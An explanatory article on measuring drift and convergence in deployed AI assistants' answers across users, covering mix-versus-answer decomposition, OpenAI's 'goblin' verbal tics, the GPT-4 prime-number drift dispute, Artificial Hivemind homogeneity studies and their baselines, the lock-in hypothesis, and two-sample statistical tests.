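# Monitoring whether a deployed AI assistant's answers shift or converge across its users

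## What population-level monitoring measures

Population-level monitoring measures whether the answers that a publicly available AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, gives across many users change in meaning over time (semantic drift) or become more alike (convergence). Ordinary quality control, by contrast, checks whether each answer is correct, polite and safe. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes population-level monitoring as a move from the question "Is this answer good?" to the question "Has the system's behavior changed?"

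Determining whether an assistant's answers are shifting or converging takes some care, because the answers vary even when the assistant has not changed, and because users keep changing what they ask.

### What an assistant consists of, and why its answers vary

The model is only one part of an assistant. The provider (the company that runs the assistant) or a business customer usually also supplies a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before each conversation that the user usually does not see. Many assistants can also search the web or call other programs, and serving software distributes users' requests among the machines that run the model. A change in any of these parts can alter everybody's answers at once. Xie lists users' questions, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as places where drift can arise, so an observer who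 records only the model's version number will miss most of them.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an assistant recommends spring with probability 0.7 and autumn with probability 0.3 when asked for the best season to visit Lisbon. Two users who ask on the same afternoon will then get different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the probabilities are the same for both. Those probabilities can themselves change. The set of probabilities over the possible answers to one question, or over all the assistant's traffic, is called its output distribution.

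Even when engineers turn the randomness down by setting the "temperature" to 0, so that the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to server load. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are online, affects the order in which the chips add. A forum summary of the paper reports that one test produced 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number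 and version of the graphics chips also matter, and that in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. Because a single changed answer is such weak evidence of a shift, an observer has to ask the same question many times and compare the proportions of different answers.

Proportions are easy to count when the answer is "spring" or "autumn". Most answers are paragraphs, and two paragraphs can give the same advice without sharing a sentence. The usual remedy is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

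cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. With embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score around 0. The measure has a known weakness for monitoring opinions, because two texts on the same subject often score as close even when one supports a proposal and the other opposes it.

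### Why one conversation cannot show a shared change

If an update raises a phrase's frequency from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 answers, a user who reads one answer will almost certainly not see the phrase, whether she reads it before or after the update. If she does see it, that is only two-to-one evidence that the answer came after the update. The phrase also doesn't make the answer wrong, since it could have appeared before the update too.

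A reviewer who reads 10,000 answers from before a change and 10,000 from after it cannot reliably detect that a phrase has gone from appearing in one answer in 10,000 to two. The expected counts are one and two, but chance alone produces two or more in the "before" sample 26% of the time and none in the "after" sample 14% of the time. With a million answers from each period, the doubling is clear, because the expected counts are about 100 and 200, with random fluctuations of roughly 10 and 14. If the answers are independent of one another, an ordinary comparison of two proportions needs about 235,000 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the assistant gives a billion answers a day, the doubling puts the phrase in another 100,000 answers daily.

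OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention in one answer was harmless. In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for the two words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's records already contained the evidence, but nobody counted the words until someone thought to look for them.

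### Changed questions and changed answers

A count of goblins over all traffic mixes two things, and a short formula separates them. Let x stand for a question and y for an answer, or for a feature of an answer such as containing a given phrase. At time t,

P_t(y) = Σ_x P_t(x) P_t(y|x)

P_t(x) is the share of questions that are x, P_t(y|x) is the probability of y when the question is x, and the sum runs over all questions. Total output can therefore change because people ask different things or because the assistant answers the same things differently. Between a time 0 and a time 1 the change splits exactly in two:

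P₁(y) − P₀(y) = Σ_x [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] P₀(y|x) + Σ_x P₁(x) [P₁(y|x) − P₀(y|x)]

The sum with the difference in P(x) is the mix effect, and the sum with the difference in P(y|x) is the answer effect. Monitoring is usually meant to measure the answer effect. Since few people type exactly the same question, x in practice stands for a kind of question.

An invented example shows how far the mix alone can move a total. The feature is advice to consult a professional.

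| Kind of question | Share in month A | Share in month B | Answers with the advice, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| Practical guidance | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Everything else | 30% | 35% | 5% |

The total is 0.5 + 4.0 + 1.5 = 6% of all answers in month A and 0.25 + 8.0 + 1.75 = 10% in month B. On a chart of the total, the assistant would appear to have become two thirds more cautious, although it treated each kind of question the same way in both months.

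The correction is to fix a reference mix and weight each conversation by P_ref(x) / P_t(x). With month A as the reference, each writing conversation in month B counts 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 times, each conversation about practical guidance counts half, and each of the others counts 0.86 times. The weighted total for month B is 6% again. Now suppose the assistant had become less cautious and included the advice in only 15% of its answers on practical guidance. The raw total would still rise from 6% in month A to 8% in month B, while the reweighted total would fall to 5%.

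ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" provides a real example of a mix effect. Users could choose a personality for the assistant, and OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 0.34 of the overall average rate. If every Nerdy user had switched to another personality and seen the word at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without a change in how any personality answered. That would be a mix effect if the chosen personality is treated as part of x. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the count for the model then in use did drop. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never released with the Nerdy setting, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had without that setting. This increase was an answer effect, which the earlier drop in the total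 did not indicate.

Reweighting corrects only for the categories the analyst has drawn, and the mix can still change within a category. If requests for practical guidance shift from recipes to symptoms, the assistant will rightly advise seeing a doctor more often. A kind of question that did not exist in the reference period gets a weight of zero, while the few remaining conversations of a kind that has nearly vanished get very large weights. The choice of reference also affects the size of the result once answers change. In the example with less cautious guidance, the fall is one percentage point on month A's mix and two on month B's. Within a long conversation, the questions also depend on earlier answers, and Xie's model accounts for this by letting each prompt depend on the whole history before it. An assistant that ends every answer with an offer of more help will therefore partly determine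 its own mix of questions.

### How much the questions move by themselves

The shares in the example are realistic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of real conversations from people who let researchers use their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Writing made up 53.70% of the Australian conversations in November 2023 and was still above 50% in February and March 2024, before other uses took a larger share. In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), writing and technical help dominated the early period, but practical guidance and information seeking had overtaken them by 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) follows individual participants and finds that their topics became more varied and more sensitive, with more questions about health and mental health. The variety rose markedly after the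 release of GPT-4o, so a comparison of traffic before and after a release may reflect changes in users' questions as well as changes in the model.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) gives the most systematic measurement of this movement. Its framework, LENS, measures shift in the prompts users type, P_t(x), but not drift in the answers. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the opening messages of English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by date, into 12 equal-sized "months"; by type of user, according to how early people had joined and how much they asked; and by place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairs of prompt sets. For each pair, they compared 1,000 prompts from each set using MAUVE, a score computed by grouping the prompts' embeddings into bins and comparing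 how full each bin is for the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

Random splits of the data scored 0.96 on average, which is the baseline for no difference. Prompts from different months scored 0.54, prompts from different user groups 0.61, and prompts from different places 0.05. The gap between months widened with the time between them. In a small sample that the two researchers read by hand, later prompts were longer and had more explicit instructions on format, so part of the change was in how people ask, which reweighting by topic would not remove. The score for places deserves some caution because the English filter missed at least one French prompt from Paris, and a few heavy users with templated prompts could also dominate a region. The results also depend on the choice of score. Perplexity, which here measures how improbable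 new prompts are to a model trained on old ones, stayed close to its value for random splits.

Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether such shifts affect a model's performance. They trained 81 small models on older or otherwise mismatched prompts and compared each with an "oracle" model trained on prompts from the same source as the test, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Their headline "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a 73% fall in performance. Across time, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, with the rest tied, while across user groups and places they lost 88% and won 1 or 2%. By MAUVE, prompts differed less between user groups than between months, yet user groups produced twice the losses. The design probably explains part of this, since the oracle for a given month also trained on all the earlier months and so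 shared much of the mismatched model's training data. Even so, the distance between two sets of questions poorly predicts how much the answers will change.

### Three places to observe from

The source of the observations determines what an observer can correct for. The provider's logs of real conversations record users' questions, the assistant's answers and the settings behind them. Only these logs contain what is needed to estimate every term in the formula, and only they are large enough to measure a phrase that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI could connect its assistant's mentions of goblins to a personality because its logs recorded the personality. However, the conversations are private, and outsiders have to trust the provider's account of them.

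An outsider can instead keep a probe panel, a fixed set of questions sent to the assistant repeatedly. Because the questions never change, there is no mix effect, and any lasting difference lies in P_t(y|x). However, the panel covers only the questions somebody chose. Asking a thousand questions once each would produce the phrase in the earlier example 0.1 times on average, so panels suit behaviour that is common or that particular questions reliably bring out. Their totals also depend on an arbitrary mix of questions. An outsider could partly correct for this by weighting the answers according to published usage figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at 28.8%, information seeking at 22.0%, writing at 21.5% and technical help at 8.5%. A panel run through a programming interface may also bypass the system prompt and search tools that ordinary users get, and a provider that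 recognised the questions could treat them differently.

The remaining source is text that people produce with an assistant and then publish, such as articles, posts and reviews. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) propose monitoring deployed systems without access to the model, its training data or its internal logs. They would look for jumps in the volume of output, reuse of the same structures across contexts, personas that persist, and similar text on several platforms. In one of their illustrations, a writing assistant serves several teams in an organisation. Each team finds its drafts appropriate, and only a comparison across teams reveals the same narrative structure in unrelated work. The paper is conceptual and has no data. Tracking published text can detect effects that no panel can, but the questions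 are missing, so nobody can calculate P_t(y|x). People also select and edit what they publish. A phrase can spread through published text simply because more people have started using the assistant.

Researchers have collections of real conversations, which fall between logs and published text, but these are small for this purpose. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five assistants, and one of its analyses uses 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT, 17,297 with Perplexity, 14,380 with Grok, 7,402 with Gemini and 946 with Claude. If the phrase appeared in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the ChatGPT set would probably contain about ten cases and the Claude set none.

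### Drift and decline

A probe panel can establish that answers have changed, but whether they have become worse is a separate question. The best-known early study of drift shows how easily people confuse the two. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. One task was to say whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that, on 500 numbers, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, although GPT-3.5 had improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023) reported that improvement in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, but wrongly described the test as one number asked repeatedly.

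Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. They ran the test again with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had shifted the opposite way. Step-by-step working did not help, because the models typically listed the divisors to try and then gave a conclusion without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt, and by that distinction the test had shown a large change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

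The objection was right about the first version of the study, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the study, which was published in the Harvard Data Science Review (Price, 2024), and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, whereas the revised study included easier numbers divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version recognised. The June version did worse on the same prompt, partly because it often ignored the instruction to think step by step, and a different prompt might have restored the old performance. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, users are still worse off when their old prompt stops working, even if a new one would bring the ability back. By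 October 2023 they had concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that some prompts needed slight changes to elicit it.

The same study's programming task is a clearer example of drift that looked like a decline in quality. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With those marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% over the same period.

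Opinion questions have no right answer, so monitoring them measures only how the answers change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 1,506 survey questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March and on 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June, but 27% of its opinions differed between the two versions. To find out how much of that difference came from sampling, the researchers ran each version twice and compared its answers. The answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

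## Convergence, and the baseline it is measured against

Convergence is a rise in how similar answers are across users, across repeated samples from one model, or across different models. Answers can drift without converging. Suppose an assistant used to recommend spring in Lisbon to 70% of the people who asked and autumn to the rest, and an update reversed those shares. Two users would still get the same recommendation 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the update had instead raised spring from 70% to 95%, their recommendations would match about 90% of the time. Repeated samples can stand in for users as long as the assistant does not personalise its answers, since everyone who types the same question then gets a draw from the same output distribution.

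Strictly, convergence means that answers become more alike over time, so detecting it takes an earlier and a later measurement. A study that measures only once can find that answers are very alike, but not whether they used to be less so. A single measurement also needs a baseline for how similar answers should be if they have only the question in common, because two answers to the same question are alike simply by being about the same thing. The main dispute over how alike language models' answers are is about what this baseline should be.

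### The direction and length of the average answer

An analyst can use embeddings to track drift and convergence separately. The analyst scales the embedding of each of n answers to length 1 and takes the average, m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n. The direction of m represents the average meaning of the answers, so it changes when the answers drift. The length of m, written |m|, represents how closely the answers agree. It is 1 when the answers are identical and smaller when their embeddings point in different directions, because they partly cancel out.

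A short calculation links this length to mean pairwise cosine similarity, the measure that most studies report. Let c̄ be the mean similarity over all pairs of different answers. Multiplying out |m|² gives n² products of the form xᵢ · xⱼ, divided by n². In n of these products an answer meets itself, and the result is 1. The other n(n − 1) products average c̄. Therefore

|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c̄, or equally c̄ = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

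|m|² and c̄ are nearly equal when there are thousands of answers, but with only a few, the self-pairs raise |m|² noticeably. If c̄ is 0.1, |m|² is about 0.12 for 50 answers but 0.4 for three. An analyst who compared |m| between a busy week and a quiet one could therefore mistake a smaller sample for convergence. Comparing c̄ instead avoids this bias.

Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, is a measure of diversity from ecology that can be computed from the same quantity. It is the average of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs, including self-pairs, so Q = 1 − |m|². Q is 0 when all the answers are identical.

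The table shows an invented assistant with two ideas and two-number embeddings, at a starting point and after each of three different changes. The last two columns are explained below.

| State of the answers | Average m | Length of m | Share of the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: half at (0.6, 0.8), half at (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Convergence alone: half at (0.8, 0.6), half at (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 50% | 2.0 |
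| Drift alone: half at (0.8, 0.6), half at (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 50% | 2.0 |
| A majority forms: 80% at (1, 0), 20% at (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 80% | 1.65 |

In the second row, the two ideas have moved closer together, so the average is longer but points the same way. In the third row, the whole set has turned by 90 degrees but is as spread out as before. In the last row, an even split has become a large majority and a small, sharply opposed minority, yet m has exactly the same direction and length as at the start. Neither the average nor mean pairwise similarity can detect such a change. Maximum mean discrepancy, which the next section explains, can detect it because it compares whole distributions.

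All of this applies to answers to one question or one fixed set of questions. Over all traffic, |m| also rises when users start asking about fewer subjects. To measure changes in the answers alone, an analyst should compute similarity for each question and then average with fixed weights, for the same reason as in the earlier example about advice to consult a professional.

### Counting ideas

Instead of averaging embeddings, a person or a model can sort the answers by the idea each one expresses. The simplest measure is then the share of the commonest idea. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores how the remaining answers divide. The effective number of ideas takes every share into account:

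N = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of idea k, and the sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. N is the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 2.0, and shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give about 1.65, so the measure detects the change in the table's last row. Both measures depend on which answers count as the same idea. If "time is a tide" counts as a version of "time is a river", the share of the most common idea rises and the effective number falls, even though no answer has changed.

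When the answers come from several models, their diversity has two sources. Suppose ten assistants each have one favourite metaphor, a different one for each, and repeat it to every user. Suppose another ten all choose evenly among the same ten metaphors. The two pools of answers are equally diverse. But in the first case everyone who uses a given assistant gets the same metaphor, and in the second case hardly any two users do. Rao's quadratic entropy separates the sources exactly:

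Q(pool) = Q(within models) + Q(between models)

Q(within models) is the average of each model's own Q, and Q(between models) is the mean squared distance from each model's average embedding to the overall average. The equation holds when every model contributes the same number of answers. Monitoring a single assistant mainly involves Q(within models). The same split works for versions of one assistant or groups of its users.

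### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were, both within each model and between models. From WildChat they extracted 26,070 English questions that allow many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story, and used 100 that human readers had confirmed as open-ended. They tested more than 70 models and give detailed results for 25, each of which answered every question 50 times. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, but drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. To compare the answers, they used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

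For 79% of model-question pairs, the 50 answers had a mean similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had a mean similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some of the overlap was verbatim. Two models of Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a line of phone cases. The paper's leading example is a request for a metaphor about time, for which Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

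Jiang and colleagues concluded that homogeneity on this scale could narrow human thought in the long run, since so many people see the same outputs. That conclusion depends on the scores being high relative to a baseline, for which they paired answers at random from the whole pool. These pairs, mostly answers to different questions, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Different ideas about the same question

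Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept the similarity scores but not this baseline. They collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, most of them newer, and found a mean similarity within models of 0.805, in line with the original result. The comparison is loose because the prompts and models differ, but it shows no sign that answers became more or less alike between model generations. They also confirmed that answers to unrelated questions, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, have a median similarity of about 0.11. Any two English answers that address the same question will be more similar than that, so exceeding this baseline is not evidence of a hivemind.

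Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar two answers to the same question are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used original answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. For 50 questions, they used clustering algorithms to group the answers' embeddings and compared answers from different groups. Because this method uses embeddings both to separate the ideas and to measure their similarity, they also had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 answers to each of 15 questions and assign each answer one core idea from the text alone. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Much of a score of 0.8 therefore reflects the ordinary resemblance between texts that answer the same question.

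The level also varies greatly from question to question, from about 0.26 to 0.90 with the clustering method. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 is therefore strict for some questions and meaningless for others. Even within a question, cosine similarity doesn't reliably identify shared ideas. It ranks a pair of answers with the same idea above a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

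Some of the original effect remains. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% (by Claude's labels) or 32% (by clustering) scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2% for all pairs of answers from the same model to the same question, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Same-question pairs therefore scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as different-idea pairs.

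That ratio is rough. The 61.2% describes answers from one model at a time, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. That percentage also may not be a share of pairs, because the corresponding chart for ordinary sampling counts questions by their average similarity. More importantly, the ratio would exceed 1 for human writers too. If some people have the same idea, all pairs of their answers will be more alike on average than the pairs selected for having different ideas. The ratio still shows that models repeat ideas, but it does not show whether they do so more than people would.

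How concentrated the metaphors for time appear depends heavily on the measure. Claude Fable 5 labelled what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers, from the same 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was no sizeable second cluster. In that sense, the answers were more concentrated than Jiang and colleagues had described. The effective number of ideas was 7.11, which suggests variety, but one model raised it by answering with long brainstorming lists. That model's 50 answers supplied over a third of all the comparisons, and without them the effective number was 2.05. A few long answers have much less effect on the share of the most common idea, which is a good reason to report both measures.

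Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Across the 12 topics in the newer collection, the most common idea's share of the answers ranged from 23% for nature to 72% for change, and time was second highest at 68%. By Rao's measure, the diversity of the metaphors for time was 0.144 within models and 0.301 in the whole pool, leaving 0.157 between models. About 80% of these answers compared time to a river, but roughly half of their variation came from differences between models, so a user who switched assistants would have gained some variety.

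Rewording the request changed some measures much more than others. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one count of the directions in which the embeddings spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be due to chance. The share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify, but the poetic answers were also harder to classify. A new system prompt can therefore greatly change an embedding measure while hardly changing the range of ideas.

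A second statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* had no baseline. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models they came from. The average was about eight, which they read as evidence that different models are hard to tell apart. If the models were fully distinct, the average would be one. At the opposite extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the figure for fully distinct models, but nobody knows what count 25 independent writers would produce.

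### Human answers as a baseline

The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that uses it constantly may be faithfully reproducing human habit. Telling that apart from a collapse in variety requires people's answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

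Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found human answers in an existing source. OpenAssistant2 is a collection of chat messages written by volunteers, and some of its questions have replies from at least three people. The researchers took 30 such questions in each of 13 languages, 390 in all, and had 23 openly downloadable models answer each one 50 times. They used the same embedding model as the two earlier studies and averaged the similarity of two answers to the same question:

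| Who wrote the two answers | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

On these questions, models were more alike than people. Which row to compare with the human figure depends on the claim. Davey and colleagues argue that comparing one model with many people is justified because people normally hear from many others but consult the same assistant. That seems right for a single assistant with millions of users. However, the comparison is not like for like, because the human figure includes differences between authors and nobody can ask one person the same question 50 times afresh. Comparing different models with different people avoids this problem and gives a gap of 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.078 to 0.108). The gap was positive in 12 of the 13 languages, the exception being Basque, where the human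 answers were more alike.

Length is the main reason for caution. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585, and longer texts could look more alike for reasons unrelated to their ideas. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters and repeated the same-model comparison with another embedding model, the gap only shrank from 0.143 to 0.134. A measure of shared four-character sequences, which needs no embeddings, gave a similar result. But the cut means that mostly complete human answers are compared with the openings of model answers, and models may well open their answers in similar ways. The like-for-like comparison between different models and different people had no length control and used only one embedding model. For five of the Qwen models, the embedded text included the reasoning written before the answer, though the gap also appears between model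 families that produce no such reasoning.

The study therefore fills part of the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. It weakens the explanation that models give similar answers merely because of the question. It does not settle whether models' answers contain fewer ideas than people's or are only more uniform in style, because three human answers per question are too few to estimate the share of the most common idea or the effective number of ideas. The models also ran without a system prompt, and none was a proprietary model behind a major public assistant. A stronger test would collect dozens of verified human answers per question, tell the models to match their length, and label the ideas in both sets.

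The study also found that the smallest models appeared very diverse in some languages, but inspection showed that their output had broken down into incoherent text. A fall in similarity over time can therefore be a sign of malfunction. The gap between models and people was larger in languages that a model translated into better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that similarity may rise as a model improves, even if no one aimed for more uniform answers.

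The natural baseline for monitoring one assistant is its own earlier answers to the same questions. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, and this comparison largely removs that effect. It does not remove the effect of changes in length or format, so an update that gives every answer the same headings could be mistaken for convergence of opinion.

### Diversity in chat logs around model releases

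In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for change over time in what users write, not in the assistant's answers. They hypothesize that a model learns opinions from people, repeats them to other people and then learns from those people again, until a population settles firmly on a few beliefs that may be false. The proposed mechanism is double counting, in which users treat the assistant's view as independent evidence although it already includes their own.

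In their mathematical model, one assistant exchanges estimates of an unknown quantity with N − 1 users. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight λ₁ relative to its own, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight λ₂. Beliefs lock in on a false value when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough for lock-in. Lock-in is still not inevitable for an assistant with millions of users, because Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems tend to give each individual less weight as the group grows. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their opinions, and they ended up near one extreme on all four topics tried. The calculation and the simulation show how the loop could work, but data are needed to establish whether it operates among real users.

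Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, with 837,989 conversations over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, from broad groups down to specific concepts. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair from users' messages. The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if the smallest shared branch is typically the whole tree, which means the concepts are unrelated. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.5 corresponds to a branch of roughly 2,300 concepts. The main analysis kept only the concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

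Over the long term, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The more specific test was whether the trend changed when the WildChat site switched to a new version of a model. The argument is that users' interests should change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of a switch points to the new version as the cause. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. Other measures mostly agreed, except at one of the GPT-3.5 switches. The paper's abstract describes sudden drops in diversity, but this method tests for a change of slope, which is a weaker finding.

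A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date and several other factors. Model switches were associated with lower diversity in all six versions, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and write that they do not know why the drops occur. They have only three switches to study, and anything else that changed on the site around those dates would affect the result. A new version can also change who uses the model and for what, without influencing anyone's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues measure a change in the questions, P_t(x) in the earlier formula, and infer from it an effect of the answers. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, by contrast, found that variety rose after the release of GPT-4o.

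A provider could test the idea far more directly by giving the new version to a random group of users, keeping the rest on the old one, and comparing how diverse the two groups' messages became over the following months. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised designs of this sort and say the companies are best placed to run them. The experiment would also record both versions' answers in the same weeks, so the provider could use the same data to check whether the answers themselves had converged.

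## Statistical tests of whether outputs have changed

A provider that releases an update, or an outsider who repeats a probe panel, has a reference sample of answers and a new sample. The two samples will differ somewhat even if the assistant has not changed. A two-sample test estimates whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the reference sample comes from output distribution P and the new sample from output distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The test reduces the two samples to one number, a test statistic, that tends to be larger when P and Q differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%. That level is the risk of a false alarm in a single test. The test's power is the probability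 that it rejects the null hypothesis when P and Q differ. Power depends on the number of answers, the size and kind of change, and the choice of statistic.

Both samples must come from the same questions, or at least the same mix of questions, so that a difference in the questions cannot cause the test to report a change in the answers. The reference sample can come from the past or from a separate copy of the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with those from a company that sells access to the same model.

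### One feature at a time

The oldest approach describes each text by a single number, such as its word count, and compares how that number is distributed in the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over t of |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap, over all values of t, between F_P(t), the share of reference texts whose value is at most t, and F_Q(t), the same share for the new texts. If 30% of the old answers and 45% of the new ones have 100 words or fewer, D for answer length is at least 0.15. With n texts in each sample and n large, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.136 for 200 texts and 0.013 for 22,000. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and it can detect a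 change in their spread as well as in their average.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by five older OpenAI models. It measured about a dozen features, including word count, the share of long words, reading ease, a sentiment score and perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. Word count and the share of words with more than six letters separated the models as reliably as most of the elaborate psychological scores. The frequency of common verbs failed to separate some pairs of models at any sample size.

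An update may reach only some users, or arrive while the new sample is still being collected. Dima and colleagues therefore mixed texts from one model, text-davinci-003, with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If a share δ of the new sample comes from the successor, D shrinks to δ times its full value. The two models were 0.365 apart on perplexity, so a mixture of 1% should give a D of about 0.004, well below the 0.013 needed for detection with 22,000 texts. Differences of 1% went undetected, while those of 4% and 5% led to rejections. Word count was the most sensitive feature, and tests on it detected a difference of 3% in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts per sample. Tests on reading ease and the share of long words missed even a difference of 10%.

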